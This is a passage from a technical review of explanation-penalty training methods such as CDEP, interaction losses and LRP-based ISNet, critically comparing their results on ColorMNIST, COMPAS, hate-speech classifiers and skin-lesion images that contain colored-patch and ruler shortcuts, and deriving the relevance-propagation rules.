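CDEP raised test accuracy to 31.0%, averaged over thirty runs, and stronger penalties gave higher accuracy. The input-gradient penalty stayed at 0.2%. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. Adding a penalty on differences between the three color channels did not help expected gradients.

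CDEP was the only method to do better than guessing, but its test accuracy was only 31%. A network that ignored color should do about as well as on ordinary MNIST, where even the small network of Ross and colleagues reached 96%. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to gray would solve the task completely, and they present the task only as a way to measure reliance on color.

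Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as the first method of its kind that can penalize feature interactions, but its ColorMNIST penalty applies only to the scores of individual pixels. If the penalty reduces the separate scores of two pixels to zero, their CD interaction equals the pair's score, which the loss does not restrict. The penalty thus pushes the network to rely on interactions, whether they represent shape or color.

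A small network shows how color can survive. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of red in two neighboring pixels, and let the output be

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For nonnegative inputs, this is the smaller of the two values, so the network detects a pair of red pixels. When $x_1$ is the group, both ReLUs have a $\beta$ of $x_1$, and the two cancel. When $x_2$ is the group, both have a $\beta$ of zero. Each pixel therefore has a CD score of zero for any amount of red, while the pair at $(1, 1)$ scores 1. A penalty on the raw single-pixel scores would be zero, even though the network responds only to color.

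*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) defines an effect as "standalone" if a feature acts the same way alone and in context, and "amplified" if the context strengthens it. The ColorMNIST penalty is meant to remove standalone effects, but the red-pair detector uses an amplified one. This may partly explain why so much of the color bias remained, though Rieger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

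The penalty can also discourage a legitimate combination of inputs. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ from the previous section needs both inputs to respond at $(1, 1)$, so it is a simple model of a shape detector. But each input has a CD score of 0.5 there, so setting a target of zero for single-pixel scores penalizes the unit.

One pixel among hundreds usually contributes very little to the raw class score, so $\gamma$ is nearly the whole of that score and mostly determines the softmax score. Much of the penalty may therefore act on the overall level of the class scores, and the rest on the pixel. The accuracy figures cannot separate these two effects. An independent TensorFlow reimplementation, *Deep Explanation Penalization (CDEP)*, has instructions for the skin-lesion, sentiment and DecoyMNIST experiments, but not for ColorMNIST.

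### Raising a feature's importance

CDEP can also be used to make a network rely more on a feature. Rieger and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica analyzed in 2016. The task is to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years from features such as age, sex, race, previous felonies and the type of charge. They used only black and white defendants, and trained networks with two hidden layers of five units each.

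They measured fairness by the share of defendants who did not reoffend but whom the network labeled high-risk. They call this the wrongful conviction rate, although the network only predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Test accuracy | False high-risk labels, black defendants | False high-risk labels, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
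| No penalty | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race removed from the input | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| CDEP, importance of race raised | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Removing race from the input did little because other features differ between the two populations. Black defendants in the data have a different age distribution, for example. Rieger and colleagues raised the importance of race and its interactions so that the network might learn to treat the same age or criminal record differently for the two groups.

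The false high-risk rate fell for both groups, and the gap between them narrowed from 0.25 to 0.19. Black defendants who did not reoffend were still about twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The rate for black defendants was 0.05 lower with CDEP than with removing race, and the standard deviation of the CDEP result was 0.04. The test set contained a tenth of the data, or at most about 600 people.

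Rieger and colleagues do not report the share of reoffenders that each network missed. A network can reduce false high-risk labels by giving fewer high-risk labels overall, and the nearly constant accuracy limits how far this could have happened but does not rule it out. They also give no separate formula or score for interactions involving race. The COMPAS experiment therefore supports using targets above zero, but it does not show that the network learned the interactions they had in mind.

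### Putting the interaction itself into the loss

CDEP could penalize an interaction directly, because the CD interaction score is calculated by subtraction from three CD scores, each of which varies smoothly with the weights almost everywhere. Each pair of groups would need three CD passes. Rieger and colleagues left more detailed interaction penalties to future work, and later researchers based them on other scores.

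Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, added separate terms for importance and interaction. Their interaction score for two phrases $p$ and $q$ is the importance of $p$ in the full sentence minus its importance after masking $q$. If the importance of a phrase is the change in output $f$ when padding replaces it, this becomes

$$\varphi(p, q) = f(x) - f(x_{-p}) - f(x_{-q}) + f(x_{-p,-q})$$

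where the subscripts list the phrases that have been masked. Their full method can also average over different surrounding words, or use integrated gradients in place of masking. The loss penalizes the squared distance of each score from a target, which is 0 if a person wants the score to decrease and 1 if it should increase.

They used this loss to adapt hate-speech classifiers trained on two other collections, Stormfront and HatEval, to posts from the social network Gab. Annotators looked at heatmaps of word importance and described mistakes in ordinary sentences, for example that "Sweden" should be neutral and "failure" should count more toward hate speech. A parser turned 40 such explanations for the Stormfront classifier and 34 for the HatEval classifier into rules and applied them to similar posts.

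Yao and colleagues trained BERT with one or both terms to find out what each contributed. The bias figure in the table is the sum, across identity groups, of how far the false positive rate for sentences mentioning the group differs from the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Penalty | F1, from Stormfront | Bias, from Stormfront | F1, from HatEval | Bias, from HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 115.6 |
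| Importance only | 44.6 | 7.2 | 36.8 | 39.8 |
| Interaction only | 43.2 | 8.5 | 31.8 | 170.7 |
| Both | 45.7 | 12.6 | 39.9 | 56.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the importance and interaction terms both improve accuracy and reduce bias. The F1 scores are consistent with this, but adding the interaction term to the importance term raised F1 by only 1.1 and 3.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. The bias results support the conclusion less. The interaction term alone increased bias for the HatEval classifier, and for both classifiers the importance term reduced bias more by itself than with the interaction term. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from ordinary importance scores.

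Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, penalizes all interactions of a feature at once. An obvious way to do this would be to penalize the mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. This fails for ReLU networks, because they are linear within each region of input space and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The interactions arise at the boundaries between regions. Di Cecco therefore takes two training examples $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, swaps the value of feature $i$ between them, and calculates

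$$Q_i(x, \tilde{x}) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x})$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with the value of feature $i$ from $\tilde{x}$, and the reverse for $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$. If feature $i$ adds the same amount whatever the other features are, everything cancels and $Q_i$ is zero. For the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the examples $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, $Q_1$ is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so it detects the interaction that the convolutional CD rules score as zero. The loss penalizes the average square of $Q_i$ over random pairs of examples.

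On a dataset of California house prices with eight features, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared test error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On a smaller wine dataset, moderate penalties reduced both the interaction and the test error in all ten runs, which suggests some of the interactions came from overfitting.

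Di Cecco also found that the size of an interaction is a poor guide to whether the network needs it. On the house prices, latitude and longitude had the largest interactions early in training, but the penalty reduced them more than a thousandfold. It reduced those of average occupancy, which were the smallest, only sixfold. Over twenty runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between early size and final size averaged 0.25. Someone who picks targets by ranking a trained network's interaction scores may therefore misjudge which ones the penalty will reduce least.

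This loss has the opposite effect to the single-pixel penalty in ColorMNIST. It favors features that act independently and would discourage the pixel combinations that make up a shape. It uses no prior knowledge of a shortcut, so it cannot by itself single out a harmful interaction. Di Cecco proposes restricting the swaps to chosen blocks of features, but tests only the general version, on numerical tabular data.

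Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, select interactions by how much context they involve. They divide an image into patches and measure how two patches interact while $m$ others are visible and the rest are masked, where $m$ is the order of the interaction. To target a range of orders, they compare the network's outputs on smaller and larger random sets of visible patches. The resulting signal emphasizes interactions near the lower end of the range and excludes those above the range, but it still contains some lower-order interactions.

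To suppress a range of orders, the loss makes the class probabilities calculated from this signal as equal as possible. Equal probabilities are a better-defined target for zero importance than a softmax score of zero, because a signal with no information about the class should not favor any class.

Suppressing low orders comes closest to the aim of the ColorMNIST experiment, since it forces a network to combine evidence from many parts of an image. Deng and colleagues found that networks trained this way relied more on the overall structure of objects. These networks did much better when masking removed only the edges of an image than when it removed random regions. They also overfitted more. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, the gap between training and test loss was 0.761 with low orders suppressed, 0.580 with ordinary training and 0.384 with high orders suppressed.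 Final test accuracies differed little, and none of the experiments included a planted shortcut feature.

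## Skin-lesion images with colored patches

The colored patches in the ISIC skin-lesion images came with the data, whereas researchers planted the shortcuts in DecoyMNIST, ColorMNIST and the edited movie reviews. This makes the patches a more realistic test of an explanation penalty. Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP improved a classifier trained on these images. Friedrich and colleagues later found no gain in accuracy from any penalty, and Heo and colleagues found that CDEP made a network better at recognizing benign lesions but worse at detecting cancers.

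### The pictures and their masks

Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 pictures, of which 2,282 show malignant lesions. They left out 2,247 pictures whose diagnosis was missing or uncertain. The diagnoses came from examining tissue under a microscope or from a consensus of experts. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues downloaded a slightly different set with the same code. They found patches, which they identify as color calibration charts, in 8,973 of its 19,298 benign pictures (46%) and in none of its 2,506 malignant ones.

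In this collection, every lesion with a patch beside it is benign, while about 20% of lesions without one are malignant. A network that uses the patch can therefore miss a cancer that has a patch beside it, or classify a benign lesion as malignant because it has no patch.

Rieger and colleagues made the masks with SLIC, an algorithm that divides a picture into segments of neighboring pixels with similar colors. A patch usually forms its own segment. They kept the segments whose average color differed substantially from what they call a typical Caucasian skin tone. Some patches stood out by hue and others by saturation or brightness, so the researchers repeated the filter with different color measures.

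This method can miss a patch that is close in color to skin. It could also mistake a dark lesion for a patch, and the penalty would then discourage the network from using the lesion. A fixed reference color would work badly on darker skin, although Friedrich and colleagues note that the pictures show only Europeans with lighter skin.

Nauta and colleagues reused the published masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch, so they enlarged every mask slightly. Incomplete masks are a problem for CDEP too, because the network can still detect a patch from its uncovered edge, where the penalty does not apply. Rieger and colleagues found that their trained network paid less attention to patches whose colors were far from skin tone, and suggested that the network identifies such patches more easily. Another possible reason is that the color filter covers them more completely.

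### The first CDEP experiment

Rieger and colleagues started from VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only the fully connected layers at the end, weighting both classes equally in the loss. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | F1, no patches | AUC, no patches | F1, all pictures | AUC, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
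| No penalty, patched pictures dropped | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

CDEP scored best in every column, but the gains are small. On pictures without patches, it raised F1 by 0.05 over ordinary training, while simply dropping the patched pictures from the training set raised it by 0.03. The difference of 0.02 is less than twice 0.012, the upper limit that Rieger and colleagues give for the standard deviation between runs.

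Dropping pictures is also much simpler, because it requires only a yes-or-no label for each picture, with no masks and no $\lambda$ to tune. However, it discards about 41% of this collection, and it would be impossible if nearly every benign picture had a patch. The network also gets no training on patches, so its response to one in a clinic is unpredictable. CDEP addresses that response directly, but none of the scores in the table measure it.

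The two columns for all pictures are of little use for judging the effect of the patch. F1 does not count benign lesions that the network correctly calls benign, so adding patched pictures to the test lowers F1 only if the network raises false alarms over them. Even the network trained without patched pictures raised few, since its F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The patched pictures must therefore be easy for some reason besides the learned shortcut. Heo and colleagues suggest that the lesions in them appear at a smaller scale.

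AUC on images without patches can also fail to reveal the shortcut. If a network adds a fixed amount to the malignancy score whenever there is no patch, every score in this test rises by that amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. F1 does change, because more benign lesions cross the threshold and are classified as malignant.

The input-gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty in the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, probably more because of its settings than the penalty itself. They conclude that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but the comparison was uneven. Memory limits restricted this penalty to batches of 16 images, and the loss became undefined at learning rates above 0.00001, so they could not search widely for better settings. Friedrich and colleagues used the same penalty and batch size on VGG16, and the model's accuracy was within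 half a point of ordinary training.

### No gain in plain accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 on about 21,000 images, which they call ISIC 2019, and tested it on two sets with the same malignant images. The benign lesions had patches in only one of the sets.

The experiment compared CDEP with five other methods, including the input-gradient penalty and RBR. A third method penalizes GradCAM, a coarse heatmap computed from a late convolutional layer. HINT rewards the network when its GradCAM heatmap matches the relevant region. The counterexample method adds copies of the training pictures with the patch pixels randomized.

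They also calculated a wrong-reason score, the share of the patch area that an explanation method still marks as important after training. They calculated it using input gradients, GradCAM and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the picture. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patched | Wrong-reason score, gradient | Wrong-reason score, GradCAM | Wrong-reason score, LIME |
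|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.4 | 93.0 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 88.1 | 94.2 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| GradCAM penalty | 88.4 | 92.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 92.3 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| RBR | 80.3 | 94.5 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| HINT | 87.7 | 92.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 87.5 | 92.6 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

No method improved accuracy on the images without patches. This is a weak test, though, because always answering "benign" would score about 80% on them if the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection. Accuracy also counts false alarms and missed cancers together, so a penalty could reduce one and increase the other without changing the total.

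RBR got 20% of the set without patches wrong, but only 5.5% of the patched set. Both sets contain the same cancers and should be of similar size, so missed cancers can explain only about 5 of the 20 percentage points of error. The rest must be false alarms on benign lesions without patches, a mistake that reliance on the patch would produce. RBR's accuracy on the set without patches also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

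Every method scored higher on the patched set, and Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks still used the patch to some extent. But the network that Rieger and colleagues trained without patched images also scored higher on patched images, so the higher scores alone do not prove that the networks used the patch.

Wrong-reason scores improved for most methods, but not consistently across the explanations used to measure them. CDEP cut the GradCAM score from 35.2% to 5.4%, but its gradient score fell only to 25.5% and its LIME score rose. The GradCAM penalty did best on GradCAM heatmaps, which the network was trained to change. A heatmap that avoids the patch is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the patch, and testing the network's predictions would be more direct.

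### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with a patch and malignant lesions. They used a small network with four convolutional layers and no pretraining. They did not test RBR, because its code was not public.

Several of the alternatives train the network to answer correctly even when the pixels under the mask change. PGD-Ex searches for the most damaging change to those pixels, while IBP-Ex calculates bounds on how much any allowed change could alter the output. Group DRO, which needs no masks, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

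| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex and input-gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
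| IBP-Ex and input-gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 65.2 |

Heo and colleagues averaged the worst group's accuracy over runs. The worst group can differ between runs, so the last column can be lower than every group average in its row.

With CDEP, the network recognized many more benign lesions without a patch, but the share of cancers it caught fell from 79.6% to 62.2%. One would expect both changes if the network stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. None of the cancers have a patch, so the shortcut had been raising their scores too.

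However, CDEP did not make the network better at telling benign lesions from malignant ones when neither had a patch. The average of the accuracies on these two groups was 67.8% without a penalty and 67.2% with CDEP. Raising the score at which the unpenalized network calls a lesion malignant would also lead to fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, and could have given a similar result. PGD-Ex combined with the input-gradient penalty had a higher average, 70.0%, though the accuracies on the two groups varied by several points between runs.

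Either of the two networks can look better than the other, or they can look the same, depending on the measure. The next table gives several measures for the pictures without patches. The accuracy and F1 figures are calculated from the group results, assuming that half of the benign pictures have a patch.

| Measure, pictures without patches | No penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
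| F1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Average of the two class accuracies | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of cancers caught | 79.6% | 62.2% |

CDEP scores higher on accuracy because benign pictures outnumber malignant ones by about four to one in this test. It also scores higher on worst-group accuracy, but partly because the worst group changed. That group was benign lesions without a patch when no penalty was used, and usually the cancers with CDEP. A doctor would probably not consider this change an improvement, since a missed melanoma is far more dangerous than an unnecessary biopsy.

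Heo and colleagues' figures for CDEP are also inconsistent. They report an overall average of 73.4%, but the three group accuracies average 77.7%, slightly above the 77.3% for ordinary training. For most other methods in the comparison, the reported average agrees with the average of the group accuracies. Their result that CDEP lowered average accuracy is therefore doubtful.

Heo and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the first experiment to the choice of measure and to pretraining. Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that could already recognize many shapes and textures, so it still had other useful features when the patch's influence was reduced. The small network had to learn such features from the skin pictures alone. The VGG16 of Friedrich and colleagues fitted its training pictures perfectly under every method except RBR, so further training on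 the labels could do little to improve its features. No study has varied the architecture while keeping the measure and the groups fixed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Patches beside malignant lesions

This collection includes benign lesions with and without patches, but malignant lesions only without them. A network could therefore make the dangerous error of calling every melanoma with a patch benign and still get a perfect score on the original test set.

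Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG16 in the same way as Rieger and colleagues, but without a penalty. They then created the missing group, malignant pictures with patches, by cutting patches out of benign pictures and pasting them into the 492 malignant test pictures. They kept only the 361 pictures in which the patch didn't cover any of the lesion, because covering part of it could change the prediction for a legitimate reason.

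For each image, the researchers compared the predicted probability of malignancy before and after adding the patch. They calculated the average size of the change, how often it went toward "benign" and how often the predicted class changed. The patches significantly increased missed cancers, a danger that the original test set conceals.

They also tested the opposite change by removing patches from benign pictures. An inpainting network, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings, replaced each patch with artificial skin. The classifier's predictions showed that it had based its benign classifications partly on the patch. To check that the artificial skin was not causing this result, they also inpainted random ovals in pictures that had no patch and measured how much the predictions moved.

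Nauta and colleagues inpainted the patches in the training images and retrained the classifier. They report that this removed the shortcut. The method keeps every image, works with any architecture and adds no term to the loss. Like CDEP, it needs masks, and if a mask is incomplete, the inpainting network can restore the patch from its remaining edge. Because inpainting is so direct, it is a natural baseline for any penalty on a shortcut that occupies its own pixels.

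Heo and colleagues ran a similar removal test on three of their networks, filling each patch in the benign pictures with an average color. Accuracy on these pictures fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% when they combined IBP-Ex with the input-gradient penalty. The results varied greatly between runs, but all three networks apparently still relied on the patches despite training meant to prevent this.

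None of the three penalty comparisons tested images with patches pasted beside malignant lesions, so they do not establish whether CDEP or RBR prevents the error that motivates using them on these images.

### Rulers, dark corners and ink

A mask that covers only the patch does not stop a network from learning other shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often photograph a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a rough count, 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones contained a ruler or similar measuring tool. The team's heatmaps indicated that networks trained with and without CDEP had both learned to use these tools as a cue.

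Friedrich and colleagues found another shortcut after penalizing reliance on the patch. In one example image, the GradCAM heatmap of a network trained with the input-gradient penalty highlighted the dark corners. They present this as a benefit, because suppressing a known shortcut can reveal an unknown one. A single heatmap cannot show whether the penalty made the network rely more on the corners or only made that reliance easier to see.

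Dark corners appear because the lens and contact plate of a dermatoscope, the magnifier used to photograph skin, block light at the edge of the picture. *CAMEO* (2026), which proposes altering the skin around lesions in training pictures, points out that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices. The shape can therefore reveal which clinic took the picture, which helps a network predict the diagnosis if some clinics contribute more pictures of cancers than others.

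These features are common. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, examined the 25,331 training pictures of the full ISIC 2019 challenge and found dark edges in 9,187, rulers in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of how to detect shortcuts in trained networks, counts only 795 pictures with a microscope-lens artifact in the same collection, presumably because it uses a stricter definition. The study removed those pictures and added artificial lens artifacts to varying proportions of the rest. VGG16 networks relied on the artifact to different extents, depending on the proportion.

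Wegley and colleagues also published masks for all of these features, which a penalty could use. They drew the ink and dark-edge masks by hand. For hair and rulers, they used a segmentation network and corrected its output where necessary. Hair and rulers share one mask file, so a penalty based on it would discourage the use of both.

Dark corners can be a problem for CDEP because it cannot penalize a feature whose input value is zero. If the network takes raw color values, black pixels are zero, so the penalty would have no effect on a completely black corner, however much the network relied on it. Standard VGG16 preprocessing avoids this by subtracting an average color, which turns black into about $-2$.

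Pen markings can mislead networks in different directions. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, cites results from the ISIC 2019 challenge in which classifiers recognized 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen markings. Bissoto connects this to the training images, where pen markings were more common beside two other conditions, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma.

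By contrast, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that blue or purple ink made models that process both text and images more likely to call a lesion malignant. Drawing such marks on artificial pictures of neutral skin confirmed the effect. The two results are compatible because basal cell carcinoma is also a cancer. Ink can make a classifier less likely to answer "melanoma" when it must name the disease, but more likely to answer "malignant" when it only has to separate benign from malignant.

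### Training without masks

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, avoided the problem of the missing group by adding their own shortcuts to images from ISIC 2017. They used faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. The shortcut was associated with one class in the training data but was equally common in both classes in the test data.

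Their method, which needs no masks, first trains a teacher network on a fifth of the data, chosen to be free of the shortcut. A student network then learns from the remaining, contaminated pictures, while an extra loss term keeps the predictions from its inner layers close to the teacher's. For the natural patches, the teacher could be trained on the pictures without patches.

The table shows the difference in the share of malignant lesions detected between images where the shortcut followed the training pattern and images where it contradicted that pattern. A network that ignores the shortcut should score close to 0. The results are for a ResNet-18, a common image network, with a shortcut that matched the class in 95% of training images.

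| Training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| CutMix | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Student with clean teacher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no shortcut in training | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, and CutMix swaps pieces between training images. Both helped with the squares but did little against the noise. The student with a clean teacher did well on all three shortcuts.

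Noise is also hard to handle with an explanation penalty because it covers the whole image, so a mask that marked it would also mark the lesion. Boland and colleagues did not include CDEP or any other explanation penalty in their comparison, and they used artificial shortcuts, so their results do not show whether the student-teacher method or CDEP works better on the natural patches.

Removing a network's reliance on known artifacts may not make it better at diagnosis elsewhere. Bissoto trained networks to resist dark corners, hair, rulers and ink, then tested them on four outside collections of skin-lesion images. The networks became more robust to those artifacts but not more robust in general.

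## How relevance propagation works and how its heatmap becomes a loss

Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of features forward through a network and gives the group one score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from one class score at the output. It divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until every input pixel has a share. The shares form a heatmap with the same shape as the image. A positive share, or relevance, means the pixel raised the class score, and a negative one means the pixel lowered it. One backward pass covers every pixel, so nobody has to choose a group first.

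Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, built an explanation penalty on these heatmaps. They call a classifier trained with this penalty an ISNet, short for implicit segmentation neural network, because it learns to separate an image's subject from its background without outputting an outline.

### The propagation rules

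Take a layer with inputs $a_j$ and weights $w_{jk}$. Before the ReLU, its unit $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j w_{jk}a_j$, where the bias counts as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. If relevance $R_k$ arrives at the unit from above, the simplest rule, LRP-0, gives each input a part in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k}\,R_k$$

At the output, the class being explained starts with relevance equal to its score before the softmax, and all other classes start with zero.

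LRP-0 becomes unstable when $z_k$ is close to zero. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k + \text{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

The z-plus rule drops negative contributions. With $(\cdot)^+$ replacing negative numbers by zero, it is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(w_{jk}a_j)^+}{\sum_i (w_{ik}a_i)^+}\,R_k$$

and the explained class starts with the sum of the positive contributions to its score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) treats z-plus as a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives z-plus.

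The first layer can have its own rule, z-B, because pixels have a known lowest value $l$ and highest value $u$. Leaving out the bias, it divides relevance in proportion to

$$w_{jk}x_j - l\,w_{jk}^+ - u\,w_{jk}^-$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. This compares each pixel with the allowed value that would have lowered the unit's output most.

The next table applies the rules to the unit from the earlier sections, $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $x = (2, 1)$. The unit's output of 1 goes directly to a class score, which passes back a relevance of 1.

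| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 1.98 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z-B, pixels from 0 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Under z-B, $x_2$ gets positive relevance because a value of 2 would have suppressed the unit even more. Unlike the other rules, z-B can also give relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. A penalty that uses one of the other rules in the first layer therefore has the same weakness that CDEP has with black corners. An ISNet uses z-B in the first layer and the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in every other layer. Bassi and colleagues found that the epsilon rule also works in the first layer, but z-B gave better accuracy in preliminary tests.

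*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes the principle behind LRP as conservation: all the relevance that enters a unit from above flows out to the layer below. In practice, conservation is only approximate, because the constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little relevance at each unit and biases absorb some too. For example, at $x = (1, 1)$, the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1, but LRP-0 gives each input a relevance of 1, for a total of 2. The remaining $-1$ goes to the bias and doesn't reach any pixel. Contextual decomposition instead splits the bias between the inputs, giving each 0.5.

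Other common layers need little extra work. A max-pooling layer sends all its relevance to the input with the largest value. Average pooling and batch normalization are linear once their settings are fixed, so the software treats them as convolutions. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, each branch gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum.

### The link with gradient times input

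*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) points out that LRP "does not use gradients". The rules as written don't, but in a ReLU network LRP-0 gives the same heatmap as multiplying each pixel by its input gradient. For the unit above, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, so their product is $(2, -1)$, as in the first row of the table.

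Bassi and colleagues prove this by following the ratio $G_j = R_j / a_j$ through the layers. Dividing the LRP-0 rule by $a_j$, and using the fact that the input to the next layer is $\text{ReLU}(z_k)$, gives

$$G_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\text{ReLU}(z_k)}{z_k}\,G_k$$

The fraction is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. This is also the derivative of the ReLU, so $G$ follows the same recursion as the gradient in ordinary backpropagation. $G$ and the gradient both start at 1 for the explained class and 0 for the others, so they are equal at every layer. At the input, $R_j = x_j G_j$ is therefore the pixel times its gradient.

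The proof requires every $z_k$ to be nonzero, but the network can have biases. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown that the equality holds for all piecewise linear activations if the calculation includes the bias terms. Removing the biases only adds exact conservation, which means that the relevances sum to the class score.

People write the LRP rules without gradients, hence the label "non-gradient", but a penalty on LRP-0 relevance is a penalty on the input gradient weighted by each pixel's brightness. Like a plain gradient penalty, it is zero for a feature that acts only through inactive units.

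### What epsilon changes

With a positive $\varepsilon$, the fraction in the recursion becomes

$$A(z) = \frac{z}{z + \varepsilon} \quad \text{for } z > 0$$

and remains 0 otherwise. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes LRP more generally as a modified chain rule, in which the ratio of each activation's output to its input replaces its derivative. For a ReLU the two are the same, so the difference between an ISNet's heatmap and gradient times input comes from $\varepsilon$ and the first-layer rule.

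If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the epsilon rule lets a unit with an output of 1 pass on 99% of its relevance, a unit with an output of 0.01 pass on half, and a unit with an output of 0.001 pass on 9%. For example, at $x = (1.001, 1)$, the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs only 0.001, but LRP-0 gives its inputs relevances of 1.001 and $-1$. The epsilon rule reduces both to about 0.09 in size.

Bassi and colleagues argue that the epsilon rule makes the penalty trainable in deep networks, where input gradients become noisy. The rule reduces the noise that passes through weakly active units. It also makes the heatmap change continuously, because $A(z)$ rises from zero without a jump. The ReLU's derivative, by contrast, jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit switches on, so a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change a gradient-based heatmap.

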